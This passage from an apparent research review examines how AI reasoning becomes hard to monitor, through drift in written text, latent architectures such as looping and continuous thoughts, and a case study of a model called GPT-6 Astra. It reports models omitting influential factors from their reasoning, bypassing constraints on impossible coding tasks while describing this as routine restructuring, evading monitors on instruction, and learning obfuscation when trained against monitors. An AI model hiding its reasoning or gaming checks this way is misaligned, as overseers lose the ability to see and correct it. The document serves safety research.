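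They also ran the public part of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests, and DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4 despite writing less, which normally makes a model harder to monitor. But its responses spanned many canvases, and the reasoning passes from one canvas to the next as ordinary text, so these tests give little evidence about reasoning inside a single canvas.

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 didn't appear in the finished text. A monitor would have to read the intermediate states to see it. With eight tokens kept at each of 256 positions, 12 revisions produce about 25,000 tokens to read for 256 tokens of output.

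The evidence supports the lower figure for this model, at least on average. Engels and colleagues stress that this result depends on how DiffusionGemma builds and trains its vectors, which start as averages of word vectors.

### The case for a continuum

The strongest reason to treat the two routes as one is that both lengthen the computation between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound is the same for a thousand unreadable tokens as for a thousand unreadable hidden states (section 4). Someone watching for a sabotage plan gets no warning, whether the model worked the plan out in unreadable tokens or in vectors.

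The middle cases also make the boundary less clear. A reader can mostly follow DiffusionGemma's reasoning even though it happens partly in vectors, while nobody can follow the reasoning of Ramji and colleagues' models, which is in tokens. A company that banned latent architectures but allowed any reasoning in tokens would therefore forbid DiffusionGemma, even though it is easier to read than the models the company would permit.

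This argument is sound for monitoring that has to raise an alarm in real time, where opaque text is no better than a latent state. It is weaker for researchers who have weeks to investigate, because opaque text is easier to decipher. Tokens repeat exactly, so researchers can collect every use of an odd word and compare the contexts, which is how Schoen and Nitishinskaya worked out what o3 meant by "watchers". They can also shuffle or swap the tokens and see what changes, as Ramji and colleagues did. Hidden states rarely repeat exactly, so a researcher has to decide which differences between them matter before doing any of this.

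### How much each step can carry

The clearest argument for a difference in kind is bandwidth. A token carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For Gemma 3 1B, that is 18 bits, compared with about 18,000 for a hidden state (see section 1). *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller vocabulary and a wider vector and gets 15 bits against 40,960, a ratio of about 2,700.

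These are upper limits, and ordinary English carries far fewer bits per token than its limit allows. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, searched for single input vectors that would make a frozen model reproduce a chosen text. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or about 4,900 bits. That is only about 3 bits per token, because the model can partly predict each word from the words before it. The limit for Llama's vocabulary is 17 bits per token, so drift could in principle produce a shorthand five times as dense as English, but it could not exceed that limit.

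The same experiment suggests that a vector could carry nearly 300 times as much information as any token. But in *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that models can't use this information freely. Adding such a vector lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even when the model also had the original text, and left it almost unable to write out answers. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting the text without representing its meaning. The search also tuned each vector from outside the model, and a model can't tune its vectors this way while it reasons.

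*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more cautious formula for the capacity of m vectors:

capacity = m × (number of effective coordinates) × log₂ (distinguishable values per coordinate)

If only 100 of Gemma's 1,152 numbers matter, and the model can distinguish only four values of each, one vector carries 200 bits, about 11 times as much as a token. Even under these pessimistic assumptions there is a jump, although it is much smaller than a thousandfold.

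Blended embeddings can in principle carry as much information as other vectors, but in practice they carry little more than a single token does. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) compared the effect of a blend with that of its most likely token alone. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the two produced almost identical hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). One reason is that the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one token, which left little to blend.

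Models also fail to preserve blends that researchers force on them. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, built a vector that blended three words, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked what colour it was. A model that preserved the blend would give red a probability of 50 per cent, but red got 99.5 per cent. Untrained copies of the same architectures preserved blends much better, and among trained models, larger ones did worse.

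Backour also shows that a blend can collapse over several steps even if the layers preserve it perfectly. Let u be the balance between two options, from −1 (all B) through 0 (equal) to +1 (all A). When neither option has an outside advantage,

next u = tanh(L × u / 2)

L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B. If L is 4, a blend of 55 per cent A and 45 per cent B becomes about 98 to 2 after six steps. If L is 1, blends of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 both end up close to equal after four steps, so the model can no longer distinguish them. In both cases, the model loses the information in the blend. The switch from evening out blends to exaggerating them comes at L = 2, and L was mostly above 2 in the two models Backour tracked.

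Unlike hidden states, abstract tokens can carry less information than English tokens. A choice among 64 tokens carries at most 6 bits, so a full chain of 128 carries at most 768 bits, one twenty-fourth of the capacity of a single Gemma hidden state. This reasoning is unreadable, but little information can pass through it. The maximum bandwidth therefore jumps when a model stops choosing tokens, while the amount a model actually uses varies by degree.

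### What training can adjust directly

Training works backwards from an error to calculate how a small change in each number would have affected it. This calculation can go through a hidden state, because a slightly different state gives a slightly different result. It can't go through a sampled token. Raising the probability of "A" from 0.70 to 0.71 usually leaves the chosen token as it was, and otherwise swaps it for a different one. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the probability of the choice:

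sampled token: update ∝ score of the whole attempt × gradient of log P(token)

hidden state: update ∝ effect of the state on the error × effect of the weights on the state

Every token in a text attempt gets the same score (see section 2), whereas each of the 1,152 numbers in a hidden-state thought gets its own correction.

This probably affects how quickly a private code can form. For a new word sense to spread through reinforcement learning, the model has to use the word that way in some attempt, and the new use has to coincide with a better score. When gradients run through hidden states, every update can jointly adjust the layers that produce a state and the layers that read it, without the model first having to stumble on the change in an attempt. Latent reasoning would therefore probably move away from anything people recognise much faster than text does. This argument rests on the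 mathematics, and a direct test would have to train the same model both ways on the same tasks.

The two differ in kind, but the difference depends more on the training method than on the medium. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) describes SofT-GRPO, which applies reinforcement learning to blended embeddings. A blend isn't a random choice from a list, so it has no probability to put in the reinforcement learning formula. SofT-GRPO adds random noise to the model's token scores before blending, then uses the likelihood of those noisy scores. This lets training treat each vector the model reasons in like a sampled choice. Conversely, a developer can use approximations that send gradients back through tokens. Sheffield and colleagues' rules exclude these approximations for this reason.

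Abstract tokens are like ordinary text in this respect. During the warm-up, errors in the answer adjust the hidden states at the abstract positions through attention, as in any transformer, but they don't pass back through the choice of token. The KL penalty in the last stage doesn't pull the reasoning towards English, because the reference model already reasons in abstract tokens.

### Descent from human language

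Pretraining gives words their ordinary meanings but does little to make hidden states readable (section 1), which suggests another difference in kind. Even when training changes what some words mean, the others help a reader interpret them. But the intermediate cases don't divide neatly into tokens and vectors.

Abstract tokens start as random vectors, so none of their meaning comes from pretraining. Ramji and colleagues found that the model came to use a few of them very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words, and they take this as a sign of a learned reasoning language. This is weak evidence, since many processes produce such a pattern. DiffusionGemma's vectors and CODI's continuous thoughts are more closely tied to human language than the abstract tokens are. DiffusionGemma's vectors are averages of word vectors, and CODI's continuous thoughts mostly translated into the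 numbers a person would have written.

Pretraining on language also seems to stop models from using the freedom that vectors offer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the continuous thoughts from versions of Coconut trained on the logic puzzles of section 3. GPT-2, which had learned language first, stayed at 99 per cent accuracy, so it didn't need the thoughts. A two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. That model's thoughts also showed signs of representing several possible next steps at once.

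So reasoning can derive from human language to varying degrees, and a latent model's reasoning can still derive from it in part. The comparison also suggests that present models are a poor guide to how opaque latent reasoning could become. Nearly all of them were trained on human text first, but the small model that depended most on its hidden states was not.

### A decision or a by-product

Private shorthand can develop in a model's written reasoning without anyone deciding on it, but a company can't adopt continuous thoughts by accident. Someone has to build them into the architecture, and that decision leaves a record that others can question before training starts.

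Filler tokens don't fit this division. Brauer and colleagues recount that early commercial models gained nothing from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use it, but only with special training. Several recent models benefit without such training. Developers didn't design this ability, and it doesn't involve any change in the text. When Brauer and colleagues told the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples, it produced its own filler in 71 per cent of attempts, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 per cent to between 39 and 46 per cent.

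The division also applies only to the choice of medium. A company can choose latent reasoning, but how readable the vectors turn out to be depends on training, so someone has to measure readability in latent models too.

| Case | Limit in bits per step | Can gradients pass back through the step? | Link to human language | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, readable text | about 18 | not normally | direct | pressure on length |
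| Private shorthand | about 18 | not normally | direct, with changed meanings | by-product of training |
| Filler tokens | 0, if fixed in advance | no | none in the content | ability is a by-product |
| Abstract tokens | 6 | not normally | indirect, through written solutions | design |
| Blended embeddings | thousands, but little more than a token in use | yes, if the developer chooses | direct, through word vectors | design |
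| Text diffusion | thousands at each position, but a few likely tokens are enough | yes, if the developer chooses | direct, through word vectors | design |
| Continuous thoughts | thousands | usually | indirect, through written solutions | design |

No ordering of the table's rows makes every column change gradually. Readability, the link to human language, and the amount of information a model actually passes on all vary by degree. The limit on that amount changes abruptly, as does whether gradients can run through the whole chain. The choice of architecture is also a discrete event. It seems most accurate to treat the two routes as one problem for a monitor reading the output, but as two for a developer trying to prevent the loss of readable reasoning.

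### Does one route lead to the other?

Drift can't turn into latent reasoning by itself, because it doesn't change the architecture. But it can make a latent architecture more attractive, since a company gives up less by switching if its model's text is already unreadable. Ramji and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages as a sign that good performance doesn't require readable reasoning, and count this among the findings that lead towards methods like theirs.

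The opposite path is more direct, because outcome-based reinforcement learning can act on latent states as well as text. Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of this training could make the latent states of models like DiffusionGemma significantly more opaque. The vectors would then drift away from readable meanings as words do, but each step could carry much more information, and training could adjust the states much more finely if gradients pass through them. A latent model that is readable at release could become unreadable in its next round of training, with no further change to its architecture.

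Pretraining also makes it hard for models to stop reasoning in language. Engels and colleagues describe natural-language reasoning as a strong local optimum that pretraining establishes, meaning that small changes away from it tend to make a model worse. They think a model would need considerable training pressure to leave it for purely latent reasoning. The collapse of blended embeddings fits this view and helps to explain why latent methods have gained so little on pretrained models. But Backour's untrained networks showed much less of this pull towards language, so it comes from training rather than being a fixed property of the architecture, and enough training towards another goal might remove it.

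## Which route explains the fall in monitorability of GPT-6 Astra?

Monitors can learn less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed this when it released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after a news report that the model loops some of its layers. Most of the fall in monitorability comes from Astra writing less, and little of it comes from garbled text. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the reduction in writing is due to Astra's architecture.

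### What OpenAI has and hasn't confirmed

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for the looping described in section 3. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The Information added that the effect on monitoring wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. The larger worry was that developers would push the technique further.

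Safety researchers reacted before OpenAI had commented on the design. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with expletives. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the looping and make reading the text useless. All three had signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

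Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that several experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it. A developer can sometimes run a trained looped model with more loops than it usually had in training, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model means training it again.

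Pachocki replied on X within hours, saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in section 1). He also conceded that monitoring could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He neither denied that Astra uses recurrence nor described how. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same post.

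OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, mentions "any architectural changes" without describing one. Later writers have treated the looping as established. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, from October, states as fact that OpenAI made the change.

The system card reproduces passages of Astra's written reasoning, so Astra still has a chain of thought. Some coverage also overstated what looping does. Kahn wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer, but that better describes a model that reasons entirely in continuous thoughts.

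A leak investigation is further, weak evidence that the report was at least partly right. OpenAI began the investigation within weeks of the report, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they dispute this and deny being The Information's source. The investigation suggests that OpenAI thought something confidential had got out, but it doesn't show which details were accurate.

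### What fell

OpenAI tested Astra with Guan and colleagues' suite from section 2, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally scored lower when the monitor could see everything, including the model's actions and final output.

Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only actions and output. Part of this gain was real, because on two evaluations Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the added material that had influenced them. On some others, the gain came from the monitor misjudging Sol.

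At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra's chain of thought was much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. Its monitorability score was also lower on almost every evaluation, so OpenAI also compared chains of thought of similar length. On three evaluations, including the impossible programming tasks, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. The gap remained on a test of destructive actions and on a set of health questions that test whether a patient's opinion influences the answer. On the health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. This is the same kind of omission as in the glove order of section 1, where the model never mentioned the purchasing manager's old job.

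These comparisons make Astra look better than it would in ordinary use. Astra writes less at a given effort setting, so matching the lengths can mean comparing Astra at high effort with GPT-5.6 Sol at lower effort. The result suggests that Astra's text is usually informative when there is enough of it, but Astra often writes too little.

The UK AI Security Institute examined the language of Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI includes the results in the system card. The reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. A reader can still generally follow it, and the institute expects that context would explain some of these phrases. The institute tested single exchanges, but it also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks, which would matter for agents that may work through hundreds of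 steps.

OpenAI found one case where wording contributed to Astra's lower scores. In short texts about the impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. Most of the score difference on these texts came from the monitor's threshold for treating text as suspicious. The example also doesn't fit drift well, because Astra's words kept their ordinary meanings. OpenAI considers the wording consistent with motivated reasoning, in which a model's reasoning justifies an action it was already disposed to take.

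Astra's coverage fell more than its legibility, as section 1 defines those terms. Monitors have more trouble with what Astra leaves out of its written reasoning than with what it includes.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading some monitors when instructed to do so.

### Pachocki's explanation

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI had relied on written reasoning and why it could now rely on it less. OpenAI can't predict how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so it has to check. Its "primary bet" for checking was to reward the results of reasoning but never the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, mainly to protect the reasoning from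 pressure to look good.

He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons:

- Models now reason while they exchange messages with people and other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between text they train on and text they leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about, and manipulating, their own reasoning.
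- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Neither garbled language nor looping is on the list. The blurred line is closest to the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues described, in which training on visible output changes the reasoning too. The system card doesn't test this. OpenAI says there that it is fairly confident it put no significant *direct* pressure on Astra's reasoning, which leaves indirect pressure open. The card does provide measurements for the other two reasons:

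| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on mathematics without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the reasoning text followed, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the reasoning text followed (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |

### More ability without written reasoning

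The time horizon in the first row is the time humans take on competition problems that a model solves 50% of the time. Astra had to answer in a single forward pass, and its horizon was more than eight times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The institute warns that it had little time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

If a model can work out both totals for the glove order, compare them and weigh the manager's old job in one pass, it can simply reply "B". The reply is readable, but it shows a monitor only the model's choice. OpenAI calls this ability a concern because it leaves monitors little to examine except the model's actions, and because it lets the model carry out more complex misbehaviour without putting it into words.

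Korbak and colleagues expected ordinary transformers to complete more and more tasks without written reasoning as they improved (section 1), so this ability doesn't require a new architecture. But Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20 per cent of a set of tasks, Astra would solve about 68 per cent. If general progress explained the whole gap, the best models from other companies would probably be closer. The result therefore suggests that something particular to Astra contributed, possibly its architecture, data or training method.

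Pachocki's figure for depth doesn't rule out the architecture as the explanation. He compared OpenAI's current models with GPT-4, not with each other. If Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

Even doubling a model's depth could matter. Researchers who measured what open-weight models can do without written reasoning estimated that the time horizon doubles each time the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, twice the depth would make the horizon about six times as long. The researchers have little confidence in the exact number because their experiments had several confounding factors. Repeating existing layers also probably helps less than adding new ones.

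On the other hand, if Astra reached twice GPT-4's depth by looping, it may still be no deeper than an ordinary model of its generation. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary models to double every three to four years as developers scale them up (section 4), and OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

### More control over the text

OpenAI measures a model's control over its reasoning with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. Following such instructions is harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for its own ends, which would make the text less trustworthy.

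Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

Two of OpenAI's examples show different kinds of control. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters. Astra did so from the start, and a reader can still follow every step of its working to the right answer. In the other, the models had to name an official from a nickname while thinking about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

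The second kind is worse for monitoring, and it depends on the model's ability to answer without written reasoning. A model that can recall or work out an answer in one pass doesn't need the text, so it can write anything there. This could explain why OpenAI found that control rose with the ability to answer without writing. It explains the physics example less well, because there Astra seems to have been using the text whose appearance it controlled.

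The increase reverses an earlier result that had been good news for monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models and found that the frontier ones followed between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of such instructions. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow an instruction, but still did not follow it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B, control fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Developers could therefore hope that the training that produces reasoning models would also keep their reasoning hard for the models to manipulate.

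Control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning. The older percentages aren't directly comparable with the new ones, because OpenAI reported only question-answering tasks for Astra and matched the lengths. The change of direction during training is more informative because it doesn't depend on comparing scores from different tests.

A difference in training might explain this. Training a small model only on mathematics does little to preserve its skill at following unusual instructions. A frontier model is also trained to write messages and use tools, and developers reward it for doing so as instructed. If the skill of following instructions carries over to the reasoning between those steps, the model's control over its reasoning would rise with training even though nobody grades that reasoning. This would fit the first item on Pachocki's list, but OpenAI has not published a test of it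 and says it is still investigating.

If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning can reduce monitorability without causing drift. The words would keep their meanings, but the model would have more control over which ones it writes, so an automated check for garbled language wouldn't detect the change.

### Could hidden computation grow with the text?

The LessWrong user's objection described in Section 4 applies to Pachocki's reassurance. The user argued that a small number of loops doesn't limit hidden computation if different loops share the values they store for earlier tokens.

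With such sharing, a model that runs its layers only twice per token could build a hidden chain of about 1,000 passes across 1,000 tokens. The model would still have to produce tokens, since each one allows another pass, but those tokens could be about anything.

Pachocki didn't say whether his figure covers the computation for one token or for a whole text, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra stores its values. The figure rules out this kind of sharing only if it covers a whole text. If it covers one token, Astra could satisfy it and still have a hidden chain that grows with every token. No public evidence shows that Astra works this way, but if it did, the company's reassurance would be badly misleading.

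One of OpenAI's tests is also evidence against a latent architecture. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and had the model work on them during unrelated programming tasks. If Astra could reason in a long hidden chain, it might have done the mathematics while writing only about the code. A monitor that could see everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning of this kind. A model's architecture might allow hidden reasoning that the model hasn't learned to use, so the test is better evidence of Astra's present abilities than of its design.

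The LessWrong user then built LatentMathBench, the informal test described in section 4. It uses long lists of calculations that such a channel would make easier. The user checked that the models used no reasoning tokens.

Astra succeeded half the time on lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could manage and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that length had less than doubled.

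The author's stricter versions remove the most obvious shortcuts and cut Astra's lead to about a factor of three. For example, division makes some results much more likely than others, so one version only swaps values and another uses only operations that can produce any value.

One forum author created the test, and it may still allow other shortcuts. It also doesn't cover other companies' latest models, because Anthropic's service blocked the author's requests to Fable 5 and 5.1. Astra's remaining lead is consistent with shared memory, a few ordinary extra loops, or training that taught it to use its layers better. Xu and colleagues' puzzles (section 4) suggest that training can matter a great deal, since models often failed to learn methods that their depth allowed. Nobody can identify the cause from the score without knowing the architecture.

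### How much each cause explains

Drift seems to be a minor cause. Astra's language is more compressed and somewhat odder than before, and this may get worse in long tasks, where there is the least evidence. But if private vocabulary were the main problem, longer texts would contain more of it, and the gap should not have closed on three evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor in these tests, might correctly interpret odd phrases that would confuse a person, so OpenAI's scores could understate the drift. However, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning is still generally understandable, which makes a large hidden effect less likely.

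There is a stronger case that general capability explains the fall. A model that can do more in one forward pass needs to write less, and Astra's chain of thought did become shorter and less informative. A company could keep its model's depth unchanged and its text in plain English, and still lose monitorability as the model improved. Neither rules against latent architectures nor a reward for clear writing would prevent this.

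Looping could be one of the things that made Astra more capable, so general capability and architecture aren't fully separate explanations. Understanding AI likewise attributes the fall in monitorability partly to smarter models and partly to looping. It bases this claim on how looping works, not on an experiment that separates the two effects.

OpenAI's denial also covers only the rise in *control*. The company says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain that rise, but in the system card it gives no similar assurance about ability without written reasoning, where looping would have its most direct effect.

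Korbak, who was investigating the rise in control at OpenAI, went further in September. He wrote on X that he and his colleagues attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture. His judgement deserves some weight because he could see internal results and was openly critical of the company. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that, after his dismissal, he said he had spent months warning about the loss of monitorability and believed OpenAI had fired him for it. He would have had little reason to play down the role of architecture to protect the company. But his posts don't include the measurements others would need to check his conclusion.

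Judging by the public evidence, most of the fall probably came from Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. Looping probably contributed to that ability, but its share is unknown. OpenAI could estimate the share by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing how well they answer without written reasoning, but it has not published such a comparison. Outsiders would struggle to estimate it themselves, because OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning and shows them only summaries of it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, up to 80 per cent of those summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

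## Do training methods that keep text readable carry over to latent reasoning?

Training methods that keep written reasoning readable mostly don't carry over, because they act on words, and a model that reasons in continuous thoughts produces no words until it answers. A looped transformer still writes, so the methods still affect its text, but they don't make the computation inside its loops readable. For models that reason in continuous thoughts, the closest substitute is to train the vectors so that a second model can translate them into text. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the first model used the reasoning in that text.

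### Readable examples before reinforcement learning

The simplest method is to train a model to imitate readable reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek did this for R1, then returned to supervised training after the first round of reinforcement learning, partly to improve the model's writing on other subjects. Imitation training limits drift only while it continues (section 2).

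This method requires collecting examples, and it may restrict what the model discovers. DeepSeek left the step out of R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. The examples can also pass on problems. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* warns that a new model could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor.

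Coconut's training starts with readable reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time, so it shows what happens as a model moves from one to the other. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed this process on the ProsQA logic puzzles from section 3. They changed a link in each puzzle so that a different answer became correct, then measured how often a model switched to the new answer on puzzles it had originally solved.

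GPT-2 followed the change 72.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 16.6 per cent with Coconut and 3.8 per cent with CODI. Coconut had followed it much more often earlier in training. During the stages with two and three continuous thoughts, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent, while the share of answers that followed the change fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. The model lost the readability it started with, because it got better at the puzzles while relying less on the links that determined the answer.

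This pattern doesn't hold for every task. When Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on arithmetic problems with open-ended answers, replacing its thoughts with noise changed more answers as training went on. The thoughts seem to matter more when the model has to produce its own answer instead of choosing between two given ones.

### A penalty for leaving the starting distribution

The KL penalty from section 2 slows drift but doesn't catch familiar words used with new meanings. A strong penalty would also limit useful changes.

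Coconut and CODI don't sample their thoughts, so there are no probabilities of different thoughts to compare. A developer could create these probabilities by adding noise, as SofT-GRPO does for blended embeddings (section 5), or could penalize the distance between a model's new vectors and its old ones. Either approach would keep the thoughts close to those of an earlier latent model. That would be useful if people could already read the earlier model's thoughts, but it wouldn't make unreadable thoughts readable.

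### A reward for using one language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the most direct attempt to make reasoning readable:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added this language reward to the reward for the answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct attempt with half its words in English scores 1.5 and a wrong attempt entirely in English scores 1, so correctness still counts for more. But training compares attempts at the same question, so when every attempt is correct, the language reward can determine which ones training favours.

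The reward slightly lowered performance. It discourages a model from mixing languages, but it can't detect when words change meaning. The model with the scrambled vocabulary in section 2 would get the full reward, because it still uses English words.

A continuous thought is a vector, so it contains no words to count. A developer could translate the thoughts into text and count the words there, but a decoder trained to write English would probably write English whatever the vectors contained. Nearly every attempt would then get the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the score.

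### A looser length penalty

Developers can also preserve detail by putting less pressure on the model to be brief. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what that pressure costs. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on science questions with a fairly mild penalty:

penalty = (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

The penalty applies only when every attempt at a question is correct. Attempts no longer than the median receive no penalty. If the median is 600 tokens and the longest attempt has 1,000, an attempt of 800 tokens receives a penalty of 0.5.

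A language model graded the reasoning for legibility and coverage on the 0 to 4 scales of section 1, and Anwar and colleagues combined the two grades by taking the square root of their product. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. In a separate test with the same kind of questions, the median length of the reasoning fell from 681 tokens to 315 and then 230. The first 100 steps produced about four-fifths of the reduction in length but only a little over half of the drop in score, which suggests that a developer could avoid much of that drop by stopping early.

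Stopping early wouldn't have protected the model's ability, though, because its accuracy on contest mathematics fell from 77.9 to 60.8 per cent in the first 100 steps and only to 58.8 per cent in the next 100. After an adjustment for length, compression also roughly doubled how often the model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning. The rate was still only about 6 per cent, but more control over its reasoning makes that reasoning less trustworthy, as explained in section 6.

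A looser length penalty makes reasoning slower and uses more compute, and it can't make a model write more than it needs to. A looped model can do more computation before each token, so it may still write little. Models with continuous thoughts usually have a fixed number of them, so they have no length penalty to loosen, and extra thoughts would add no words.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the grader's view

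The best-known safeguard is to reward a model's results but never its reasoning, which Pachocki called OpenAI's "primary bet" (section 6). The paper usually cited on the danger of training on the reasoning itself is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. It showed that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to see in the text.

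Companies have found this hard to do. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they had seen it in 1.5 per cent of attempts in the affected stage. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function when training its Mythos model, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

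OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. Redwood Research's reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the accident had raised about releasing the models. The rest is about rare events. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked those attempts down, that would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). An average score wouldn't reveal the effect, but in a very large training run it could teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident had suppressed such evidence.

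If nobody grades the reasoning text, nothing in the reward keeps its language clear, but grading it for clarity creates the pressure that Baker and colleagues warned about. The danger depends on what the reward measures. DeepSeek's language reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so a model gains nothing by leaving out a plan to cheat. But DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward that judged the whole response, including the reasoning. A model can raise that score by leaving harmful thoughts out of its text while still acting on them. For helpfulness, DeepSeek graded only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

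Using a language model to grade reasoning for clarity would be riskier than using a word count, because the model might also give lower scores for objectionable content. Rewarding reasoning that helps a monitor seems more promising, but Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this produced limited and inconsistent gains.

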